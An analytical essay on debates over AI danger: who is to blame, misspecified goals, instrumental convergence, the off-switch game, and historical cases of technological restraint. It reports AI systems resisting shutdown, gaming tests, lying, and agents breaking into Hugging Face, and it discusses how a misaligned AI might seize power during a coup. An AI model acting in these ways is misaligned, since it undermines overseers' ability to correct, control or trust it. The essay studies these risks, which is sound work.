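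Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that happen at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations slowly adopt the products and change how they work. In Narayanan's slides on the argument, language models are the invention and an AI code editor is a product. Individuals who build simple apps with it are early adopters, and a world where people routinely have software made just for them would be full adaptation. They argue that in fields where mistakes can kill people, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because hospitals and regulators want evidence first, and a high score on a medical exam doesn't show that a model is useful in a clinic.

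These delays give people time to keep control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their work specifying tasks for AI and supervising it. They recommend familiar safeguards such as audits, monitoring, automatic shutdowns and giving a system only the permissions it needs. They argue that stories in which a machine pursues a silly goal to the point of catastrophe assume that someone gave it enormous power before it had proved reliable with less. They would rather make society resilient than restrict powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because they fear, as do Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, that power would become concentrated. According to a review in Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor also think that laws against the catastrophic harms of human-level AI would be premature, because legislators would aim at the wrong targets.

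In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified in a companion essay that a normal technology can still have strange and unpredictable effects. That November they published an article with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect AI to surpass people soon. Both sides agreed that AI able to do essentially all human cognitive work would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it that soon, so a large part of the dispute is about when such AI will arrive.

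Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is reassuring only within two limits. Slow adoption protects hospitals, but it doesn't delay a company that uses its own model the day training ends. The incidents that both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 happened during tests, before any cautious customer could have refused the product. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary security would have prevented these incidents, which is roughly Kaplan's view. Their argument also doesn't address the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which adoption is slow. Each hospital or ministry might decide sensibly, after years of evidence, that AI does a particular job better, and together those decisions could still leave people with little influence.

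### Blaming people and fearing machines

The main objection to these views is that blaming people does not rule out fearing machines, because people may build a machine they cannot control. The Salon columnist's cable-car comparison allows for this, since the man who released the brakes is to blame, but the moving car still endangers anyone at the bottom of the hill.

Quiggin's column illustrates the point, perhaps more than he intended. He wants the user or the company to pay for any damage, never "a piece of code". But he also says nobody can tell from a large model's parameters why an agent acted as it did. He expects agents to treat the constraints placed on them as further obstacles to get around, so he wants companies to give up many of the abilities that make agents useful, including logging in with passwords. Someone who mainly feared the machines could endorse nearly all of this.

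The dangers can also make each other worse. In a forum discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant argued that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't use people to monitor it, because most people would oppose the plot. Getting rid of staff who might disobey him would also remove people who might notice if the AI stopped following his orders.

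Critics of the industry reply that talk of rogue machines draws attention away from those who profit, even if the danger is real. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligence the ultimate "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for an arrangement that passes blame along until it disappears. The essay argues that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI presented itself as the discoverer of a mysterious creature when it should have explained why it had aimed a weapon and switched off the safety lock.

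The events of September 2026 only partly support this claim about what such talk does to public debate, because the companies did not escape attention that month. Coxon accused two companies by name while warning about machines, and the warning led Senator Bernie Sanders to promise a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause AI development. The Contrarian itself granted that the panic had more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation. Stilgoe's concern about what the regulation would cover is harder to dismiss, because a law that only banned superintelligence would do nothing about copied books, lost jobs or the industry's existing power.

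## The case that well-meaning designers can still build a dangerous machine

Most of the critics who answered Coxon traced the danger to somebody's greed, carelessness or ambition. According to an older argument, a designer free of all three could still build something dangerous, because a person can want good things without knowing how to build a machine that brings them about. If that is right, claim (b), that the danger lies in people and not machines, is at best half true, and better values among designers would not be enough.

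### Purposes that people state badly

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the idea that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change course. His counterexample was a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and chose the move with the highest score. From time to time it stopped playing and searched the record of past games for weights that fitted the wins better than the losses. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it.

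The program had become better at checkers than its programmer, but it was still doing what he wanted, which was to win. In Wiener's other examples, the problem is the aim itself. He thought the military might well use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Humanity would probably not survive enough nuclear wars to train such a machine on real ones, so programmers would have to use a war game. If the game's scoring rules differed from what the country cared about, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. Similarly, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner went bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

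The owner could have stopped the factory at any point but did not know in time that he needed to. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot sense where his limbs are, so he cannot stand up. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

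Nobody in these examples has bad values. A competent owner would tell the factory to stop when the warehouse was full, but he has to think of every such limit beforehand, and he may learn about a missing one only from the damage. A 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams quotes the journalist Fareed Zakaria making a similar point about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Their training had encouraged persistence, collaboration and resourcefulness, which most employers would praise in their staff.

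### Intelligence without the right goal

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued against counting on a machine's intelligence to stop it from bankrupting its owner. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A machine could therefore work out exactly what its owner meant and still carry on making bottles, because its goal is to make bottles, not to do what the owner meant.

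The thesis draws some support from David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, learning what people value does not by itself make a machine care about it. Bostrom thought the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. Perhaps moral truths would move any fully rational being, but a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty for grasping them. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly for the other days of the week.

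This is a claim about what is possible. It doesn't tell us which goals a company's training is likely to produce, and Bostrom himself noted that it doesn't imply that giving a machine some chosen goal would be easy. (Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of his at Oxford, later defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*.)

Bostrom's other thesis, *instrumental convergence*, holds that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. A machine can do more towards its goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has reasons to prevent people from changing its goal, to improve its own reasoning and to gain resources. Even a goal as modest as making 32 paperclips might not limit its use of resources. After making them, it could keep using more to recheck the count, as long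 as nothing else it could do had a higher expected value.

The argument has important qualifications, several of them Bostrom's own. Gaining resources has drawbacks and may not be worthwhile for a machine that faces rivals of similar power. The argument also assumes that the machine's goal extends some way into the future. A system whose only aim was to complete its next reply would have much less reason to resist being shut down afterwards.

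Bostrom did allow that designers' values can matter. He wrote that if designers can engineer a system to stably pursue the goal they set, then anyone who knows who they are and what they want can predict something about what it will do. But this depends on the designers being competent enough to build such a system, and kind designers may be no more competent than cruel ones.

### What happens when designers select by a score

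Developers train language models towards a score that is only a proxy for what they want. A simple calculation shows what can go wrong.

Suppose a designer has 1,000 options. She cannot see each option's true value *V*, but she can see its measured score *M* = *V* + *E*, where *E* is the measurement error. *V* and *E* are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She picks the option with the highest score.

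The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. Scores are more spread out than that, with a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any score is luck:

E[*V* | *M*] = *M* / 2

The winning option's expected true value is therefore only about 2.3, half its score. If she could have seen the true values, she would have found an option worth about 3.2.

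Despite that shortfall, the imperfect score helped her a lot, because an option picked at random would have been worth 0 on average. Searching a million options raises the expected true value to about 3.4, with an average winning score of about 6.9. An imperfect score therefore isn't enough to show that the result will be a disaster.

A side effect that the score ignores can supply it. Suppose that a score *s* now measures the intended benefit exactly, but that each option also does unmeasured damage of *s*²/4. An option that scores 2 is worth 2 − 1 = 1, and an option that scores 4.6 is worth about 4.6 − 5.3 = −0.7. If the scores are spread as before, a designer who compares eight options will typically find one that scores about 2 and does some good, while a designer who compares 1,000 will typically find one that scores about 4.6 and does more harm than good. The bottle factory works like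 this, since the early bottles sell and the later ones fill the warehouse.

Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve, can have a similar result. If, in the original example, one option in 100 triggers a measurement error that adds 10 points to its score, about ten of the 1,000 options will get the extra points. One of those ten will almost always win, with a score of about 12 and an expected true value of about 1.1. This is still better than picking at random. But if the average option were worth −2 instead of 0, as a random change to a power grid might be, the winner's expected true value would be about 0.3 with ordinary errors and about −0.9 with the extreme ones.

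The designer's good intentions don't change any of these figures, although they may affect how carefully she checks. She could have a colleague remeasure the top ten options by a different method, which would catch many of the extreme errors but not a side effect that neither method measures.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that designers stop giving machines fixed goals. Instead, a machine would aim to do what is best for people, but be uncertain what that is and treat people's behaviour as evidence about it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, shows when such a machine would let a person switch it off.

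In the game, a robot has a plan and three choices. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Waiting can be the robot's best choice. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The off switch is useful to the robot because the human knows something about her own interests that the robot does not.

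If she is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which still beats acting as long as *e* is below 40%. But a robot that is 99% sure of the plan gains from waiting only if she is wrong less than 1% of the time. In this simple version, the robot should wait whenever the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A 2025 follow-up, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, likewise found that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

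Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged limits to their approach. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. Designers also cannot make the machine as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then be useless, and the loss of value gets worse as the number of possible actions grows. A machine with another way to learn people's wishes might disable the switch, learn what they want, and then decide for itself.

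A larger difficulty is that the game assumes the robot aims at the human's good. Designers of a real system would have to produce that aim through training, and the argument says this step may fail. Russell seems aware of the problem. *AI models do reflect our values*, a page of readers' letters in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026, quotes him as saying, "We are not sure we can reliably make models share our values". One reader, Jan Phillips, replied that the models already reflect our values, namely the pursuit of power and profit that drives most business decisions. But a company may train a model out of greed without the model becoming greedy.

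### Why it might not matter who builds it

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), took the argument to its most pessimistic conclusion. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards a system for how it behaves, and leaves in place whatever internal machinery happened to produce the rewarded behaviour.
2. That machinery may produce very different behaviour once the system is far more capable and its circumstances have changed.
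3. A superintelligence pursuing aims of its own would come into conflict with people and would win.
4. Engineers normally solve problems like this by trial and error, but after losing to a superintelligence nobody would get a second trial.

*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, part of the book's online supplement, concludes that it makes no difference whether "good guys" or "bad guys" build the AI, because "the AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." It also argues that being careful would not help much. The operators at Chernobyl ran a reactor that physicists understood well, and neglected the safety manuals. AI researchers, it says, have no comparable manual. If so, AI companies are not much like Kaplan's toymakers.

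A high risk isn't enough to show that it doesn't matter who builds the machine. If a careless team had a 1% chance of success and a careful one 30%, it would matter a great deal which team went first. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion requires every team's chance of success to be close to zero, and other people who take the danger seriously disagree that it is. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. "It seems to me like risk is very elastic to how much people try," he wrote.

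### Models that learn from human writing

Many people think these arguments describe the wrong kind of machine. Bostrom's sand-counters and paperclip-makers are examples from the space of all possible minds. Developers train language models on human writing, which is full of human norms, rather than picking them at random from that space.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues on these grounds that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. They learn to produce answers that satisfy people, and such answers generally have to be good as well as correct. The paper claims there is zero probability that a model asked how to supply a paperclip factory would suggest using human flesh. Zero is surely too strong, since human writing also contains cruelty. The weaker claim that training on human text makes some goals much more likely than others seems right, and it is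 consistent with Bostrom's thesis.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the modest point too. In another part of the online supplement, they answer "Yes, but this doesn't help much", because they think caring about people in exactly the right way is still a very narrow target. They also say that for a large language model (LLM), predicting people is different from resembling them. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She becomes very good at this without getting drunk, and getting drunk would make her predictions worse.

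This shows that a model can imitate kindness without being kind, but not that the imitation will stop. A nurse who only pretends to care still gives her patients the right medicine, as long as she keeps up the act when nobody is watching and in situations she hasn't rehearsed.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, disputed that the target is narrow in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He granted that a machine which reshaped the world to fit slightly wrong values might leave nothing that people care about. But he thought designers should aim lower, for a system that follows instructions and reliably rejects options such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Its motives could be quite strange as long as they led to safe behaviour in the situations it actually met. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would, but many are still reliable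 enough to use.

Carlsmith also objected that pessimists count only the bad news. If a chatbot that threatens its users is evidence that alignment is hard, then the much larger number of well-behaved chatbots ought to be evidence that it is easier than they feared. The objection is fair, but the two kinds of evidence may not have equal weight. Bostrom pointed out that a system might cooperate only for as long as cooperation served its goal. If a trustworthy system would pass a safety test 99% of the time, and a system that behaved well only under observation would pass 98% of the time (again, invented figures), a pass would barely help us tell which one we have. Good conduct is much better evidence against simpler faults, which would tend to show up whenever a model was given a slightly unfamiliar input.

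By 2026, people who worked on AI models generally agreed that the models had come to behave fairly well in ordinary use. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which an Anthropic researcher first wrote for colleagues, grants that most current models are pretty well aligned. In *Alignment is not solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike wrote that the problem increasingly looks solvable, though he noted that early models trained heavily on tasks had shown worrying signs, including frequent lying and cheating on software tests. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more guarded, saying that more capable models are also better aligned, but that alignment is not improving as fast as the stakes are rising.

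In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explained why a model's good conduct might not last. He called generalization the fundamental challenge, because more capable models work in situations less and less like those in their training. One of the two main methods he described is to reward a model for following a specification, which works well on average but depends on how many kinds of situation the training covered. During the Hugging Face incident, for example, the agents refrained from tricking people into giving them access, but did other things that plainly went against the spirit of their training. The other method is to rely on the good side of what the model absorbed from human writing. Enough training on very hard objectives can wear this away, because the model learns to bend its decent-sounding reasoning towards whatever achieves the objective.

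That second weakness matters for the objection from human text, because developers train models further after training them on that text. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that models matched people's choices slightly less well after the later stages of training than before them. This is only indirect evidence, because the study measured resemblance to human behaviour, not goodness. However, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that text about AI in a model's first training still influences its behaviour after later training.

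Along with good norms, an AI may inherit people's dislike of dying and the liking for power that many of them have. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks AI systems have no underlying motivations, but Common Dreams quotes him as warning that "an AI trained to act like a human will probably adopt self-preservation behavior". A model might therefore resist shutdown because it copies people, without any of the planning that Bostrom described.

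The objection from human text is strong against anyone who treats a random goal as the default, but weaker against Pachocki, because his argument requires only that nobody can yet tell how far the good conduct extends. The systems that worry him most will have more freedom than today's and do longer tasks that people find harder to check, so the record of today's systems is least informative about them.

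### What designers still decide

Even in the most pessimistic version of this argument, somebody has to decide to build the machine. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a builder's good values would get into a superintelligence, but they also insist that stopping is possible and "might not even be all that hard". Wiener ended his 1960 article by denying that the value of knowledge justifies rushing to use every new power it brings. A designer's values can therefore matter a great deal before training starts and again before release, even if they have little influence in between.

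The values that matter at those points may not be the ones people usually hope for in a designer. A designer who loves humanity and is sure that her model will too might release it sooner than a cynic who is afraid of being sued. If the argument is right, designers mostly need to admit what they don't know and accept what they lose by waiting. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI will withhold further scaling as needed, but in the same essay he wrote that it directs its research towards self-improving AI because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. The technical argument doesn't require a company to stay at the frontier, so trying to stay there is a choice about values.

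But one company's restraint may achieve little if its competitors carry on. So Yudkowsky and Soares put their hope in governments, and think the main obstacle is that world leaders do not yet understand the danger.

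## What history shows about motives and restraint

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that governments will stop AI, which assumes that people can stop a technology. Ellul largely doubted that they can. History is relevant to this dispute and to claim (a), that technology pursued for its own sake tends to turn out badly. Supporters of claim (a) have usually illustrated it with examples and seldom tested it.

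### Four technologies

If claim (a) is right, technologies that people began out of technical interest should have done more harm, on the whole, than those they began in order to help someone. Here are four well-known cases:

| | Main motives | Warnings at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Laser** (1960) | Curiosity about molecules and light | Newspapers predicted a death ray | Eye surgery and fast internet, but also guided bombs |
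| **Leaded petrol** (1923) | Profit from more powerful cars | Several from experts, before it went on sale | Brain damage in millions of children |
| **Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs** (1928) | Safer refrigerators, and selling them | None for more than 40 years | Safer refrigerators and a thinner ozone layer |
| **Haber-Bosch process** (1909–13) | Fertiliser to prevent famine, and profit | Chemists knew that the same product could make explosives | Food for billions, munitions for a world war, polluted water |

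The laser is a strong example of Flexner's argument. It began with the physicist Charles Townes, who wanted shorter radio waves to study molecules. Two senior colleagues at Columbia University told him he was wasting money on a device that would never work. It worked in 1954, with microwaves, and Theodore Maiman built the first visible-light version in 1960. Maiman's assistant joked that it was a solution looking for a problem, but by the end of 1961 doctors had used a laser on a patient's retina.

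Leaded petrol is the worst of the four, but it fits claim (a) badly because the fuel was a means to revenue rather than technology for its own sake. General Motors wanted bigger, faster cars, which needed a fuel that wouldn't "knock" (burn unevenly in the cylinder). In 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at the company's laboratory found that a little tetraethyl lead prevented this. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, writes that lead was neither the only additive they had found nor technically the best, but a penny's worth would treat a gallon. Midgley calculated that it could earn about $36 million a year.

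The company had plenty of warning. In October 1922, a chemist wrote to the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985, *A 'Gift of God'?*). The official responsible for such research opposed an investigation, partly because it might take a year, and recommended relying on industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked, Midgley admitted that there were no experimental data. General Motors then paid the Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust, and by 1924 the contract let its marketing company veto anything the bureau wanted to publish.

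That October, five of the 49 workers at a lead plant in New Jersey died and another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Kovarik counts seven deaths. Midgley blamed the workers. According to Kovarik, he also poured the liquid over his hands in front of reporters and held a bottle of it under his nose for a minute to show that it was safe.

Midgley's work on CFCs had a more humane purpose. Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as sulphur dioxide and ammonia, which could poison a family if they leaked. In 1928 his team found that CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable, and in 1930 he demonstrated this to an audience of chemists by inhaling some and blowing out a candle. This time he was right that the people in the room were safe. The wider danger became apparent only in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift into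 the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and the chlorine they release destroys ozone.

The review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (2022) treats lead and CFCs as the same error, adopting a promising technology without considering its consequences. That seems unfair to the makers of CFCs. The makers of leaded petrol ignored a known poison, but the tests a careful refrigerator company would have run in 1930 were unlikely to reveal a reaction many miles up in the atmosphere.

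The Haber-Bosch process makes ammonia, the basis of most artificial fertiliser, from nitrogen in the air. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that wheat-eating countries would run short of food unless somebody learned to do this. Fritz Haber managed it in the laboratory in 1909, and Carl Bosch had a factory running by 1913. By common estimates, roughly half of humanity now eats food grown with this fertiliser. But the ammonia probably also lengthened the First World War, by supplying Germany's explosives factories after the British blockade cut off nitrates from Chile. And fertiliser that washes off fields leaves parts of the sea without enough oxygen for fish.

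### Why these cases cannot settle the matter

Good motives can therefore produce harm, and curiosity can produce benefits. Motives don't always decide the outcome, but claim (a) only describes a tendency, and four cases are too few to test it.

Suppose that technologies begun for human benefit do serious harm 5% of the time, and those begun out of technical interest do so 10% of the time. That difference would matter, but a historian with two examples of each kind would learn almost nothing about it. Both examples would turn out harmless 90% of the time (0.95²) for the first kind and 81% of the time (0.9²) for the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, she would need about 430 technologies of each kind. She would also have to choose them without knowing how they turned out, and the four above are famous partly because of their outcomes.

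She would then have to sort them by motive. The motives behind the laser seem mixed, even though it looks like a clear case of curiosity. The American armed forces paid for much of Townes's work, and Gordon Gould, who designed a laser independently in 1957, was already thinking about uses and a patent. Haber was trying to win an argument with another chemist, Walther Nernst, about how much ammonia the reaction could yield, while the company that employed Bosch wanted something to sell. Not everyone would agree on the outcomes either. Most people would call Haber-Bosch a great benefit because it feeds billions, but they might disagree about how to weigh the war dead against that benefit.

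The cases suggest that how people respond to warnings may matter more than the original motive. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, 13 years after the 1974 warning about CFCs. About 50 years passed between the first warnings about leaded petrol and the first American proposal to remove the lead on health grounds. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, that proposal, made in February 1972, relied on a reading of the Clean Air Act that let regulators act without irrefutable evidence of harm. By then, Ethyl and its allies had spent decades funding much of the research into whether leaded petrol was harmful.

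According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted in April 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, except that somebody knew of the danger early, when change was still easy. People did restrain the technology for a while, but they gave up too soon. New York City banned the fuel for more than three years, and production stopped for over nine months in 1925. Sales in the city and production both resumed after federal health officials found no immediate threat to the public.

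### Inventions that several people make at once

Inventions that several people made independently are the best evidence that nobody can steer technology for long. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, and we would still have had the telephone without Bell. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each developed a jet engine in the 1930s without knowing of the other's work. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 independently repeated discoveries and inventions, and asked whether inventions are inevitable.

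Double inventions support a fairly weak kind of inevitability. Swer describes a strict version of determinism, on which past technology and the laws of nature allow only one future course of social change, but notes that hardly anyone has ever held it. Most writers who are called determinists think that technology shapes or limits what a society does. Double inventions don't establish even that, since they show when a device became possible and wanted, but little about what people then did with it. Whittle and von Ohain also lived in countries that were rearming and wanted faster aircraft. Ogburn and Thomas's list necessarily leaves out anything that people could have invented but didn't.

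One inventor's restraint may barely change the chance that a device gets built, but restraint by many inventors together can reduce it greatly. Suppose, for illustration, that ten teams each have an independent 30% chance of building a device within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If one team drops out for reasons of conscience, the chance falls only to 96%, so its members may well feel that their sacrifice was pointless. But if a law or professional norm cuts every team's chance from 30% to 2%, the chance that somebody builds the device falls to 18%.

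### Technologies that people gave up

Katja Grace, a researcher who founded the group AI Impacts, has looked for cases in which people did hold back. The group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect them. This definition usefully excludes technologies that were dropped because they were unprofitable or would mainly have hurt whoever built them. For each case, the group examines how much value people gave up and why.

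Most famous examples of restraint only partly pass this test. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, in which researchers splice genes from one organism into another. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) recounts that scientists who met at Asilomar in California the next year agreed that the work should continue under stringent guidelines, and that their conclusions influenced official American rules. Those rules became looser as the feared accidents did not happen. The biologists had given up some months of work but kept the technology, and anything that escaped from their dishes would have infected them first.

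President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the whole class of weapons, opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty provided no inspections to check their claim. The United States kept to its ban without any guarantee that the Soviet Union was doing the same, but Nixon had given up little, because he had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones.

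Making heritable changes to the genes of human embryos is a better example. It offers benefits to some families and potentially large profits to clinics. At an international summit in 2015, scientists declared it irresponsible to go ahead until they had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to follow, but he does not appear to have done so.

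The norm held after one person broke it, partly because one reckless birth did not force anyone else to respond in kind. He said he wanted to protect children from a disease, so he did not lack human values either. The restraint may not last, because by late 2025 American start-ups were raising money to study the technique.

### Mirror bacteria

The most instructive recent case is the mirror bacterium, an organism that does not exist. Many molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, and life uses mostly one form of each. For example, proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, while the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise it, and neither might the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

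The biologists Adamala and Glass began working on a mirror cell in about 2018, as they describe in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*. They call themselves "passionate defenders" of research with few limits on curiosity, and say that many breakthroughs in their field would not have happened without such research, which is Flexner's argument. But in December 2024 they were among 38 researchers who warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Adamala and Glass think work towards mirror life should stop unless compelling evidence emerges that the bacteria would not pose unacceptable risks. This puts the burden of proof on the builders, as Jonas wanted.

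The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have since said they won't fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, according to ECOticias. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible, and a UNESCO committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In July the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Stopping privately funded work will need further legislation, according to a footnote in the policy. No treaty bans the creation of mirror organisms, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out.

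Scientists disagree about how bad the danger is. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) describes a September 2025 workshop where participants' opinions varied widely on whether an immune system would respond to a mirror cell and whether such a cell could survive outdoors. One speaker thought that a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, might be a red line, while another thought it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk. Building the organism would be the most direct way to settle the argument, but the warning is meant to prevent exactly that.

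The scientists behind the warning believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. If so, this is a success, but so far an easy one. Chemists can make mirror molecules for drugs without making a mirror organism, so people lose little by giving up the organism. The organism is also perhaps 10 to 30 years away, according to Glickstein (2026) in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, though advances in synthetic biology and AI could shorten the wait. Restraint will be harder if ordinary drug research brings laboratories within a step or two of a living mirror cell. The case also doesn't quite fit Grace's definition, because a microbe that can infect almost anything may well infect the people who made it.

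AI is a much larger temptation than any of these. Companies already earn billions from it and governments want it for their armies, so the record of restraint gives only modest grounds for optimism. It does show that people sometimes hold back before a disaster, and that this restraint sometimes starts with the people closest to the work.

### Who decides, according to *Power and Progress*

People can also steer a technology by choosing which version to build and who gains from it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that powerful people usually make these choices, and that new machines do not automatically make everyone richer.

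Economists have often expected machines that make workers more productive to raise their wages, because employers will compete to hire them. Acemoglu and Johnson reply that employers care about what one *extra* worker would add. Suppose 100 people make 1,000 shirts a day, and a new machine lets ten people make the same number. Output per worker has risen from 10 shirts to 100, but if the owner cannot sell more shirts, he has no reason to hire an eleventh person. Wages are likely to rise only if the technology also creates new work for people, or if workers have enough power to demand a share of the gains.

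Early industrial Britain is one of Acemoglu and Johnson's main examples. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Hours grew longer, children worked in the mills, and the income of handloom weavers collapsed. Wages rose much faster later in the century, which Acemoglu and Johnson attribute partly to technologies like the railways, which created new kinds of jobs, and partly to trade unions, factory laws and the extension of the vote.

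Critics dispute both the facts and the lesson. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, has produced a more optimistic wage series for the period. Even if wages did stagnate, the choices of mill owners may explain only part of the stagnation, because Britain also had a long war with France, very fast population growth and a tax on imported grain. The economist Noah Smith and others doubt that anyone can tell in advance which inventions will help workers and which will replace them. This seems to me the more serious problem for anyone who wants to direct research, but it doesn't affect the case for unions and factory laws, which can work without such forecasts.

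If Acemoglu and Johnson are right about Britain, their history supports the view that people can steer technology, but it gives little support for beginning with designers' values. The mill workers' lives improved after they gained power over their employers, and there is little evidence that the employers had become kinder.

### "If I don't build it, someone worse will"

People who work on something they think is dangerous often say that if they refused, the work would only go to somebody less careful. Coxon described this belief as common at Anthropic. The argument is respectable, and its strength depends on numbers that people who make it seldom state.

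Suppose a careful company could build an AI system with an 8% risk of catastrophe, and a careless rival could build one with a 10% risk. If the careful company abstains, the rival builds with 90% probability. (All these figures are invented.) The possibilities are:

| What the careful company does | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Abstains | 0.9 × 10% = 9% |
| Builds, and the rival gives up | 8% |
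| Builds, and the rival still builds with 90% probability | 1 − (0.92 × 0.91) ≈ 16% |

Building carries less risk than abstaining, 8% rather than 9%, but only if the company's system displaces its rival's. If it adds a second dangerous system instead, the risk is nearly double that of abstaining. The company would have to be about 88% sure of displacing its rival before building became the safer choice.

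The 16% figure assumes that the two systems fail independently, which may be too pessimistic. Both might fail for the same reason, so that the careful company's system fails only when the rival's would too. The risk when the company builds without displacing anyone is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 8% = 9.8%, which is much lower than 16% but still worse than abstaining.

A company might reply that it can make its rival safer by staying in the field, for example by publishing safety research. If failures are independent, it would have to cut the rival's risk from 10% to about 1.2% to make up for the danger of its own system, which is a large reduction to expect from a few papers. These calculations leave out the technology's benefits, which might justify some extra risk, but appealing to those benefits is a different argument.

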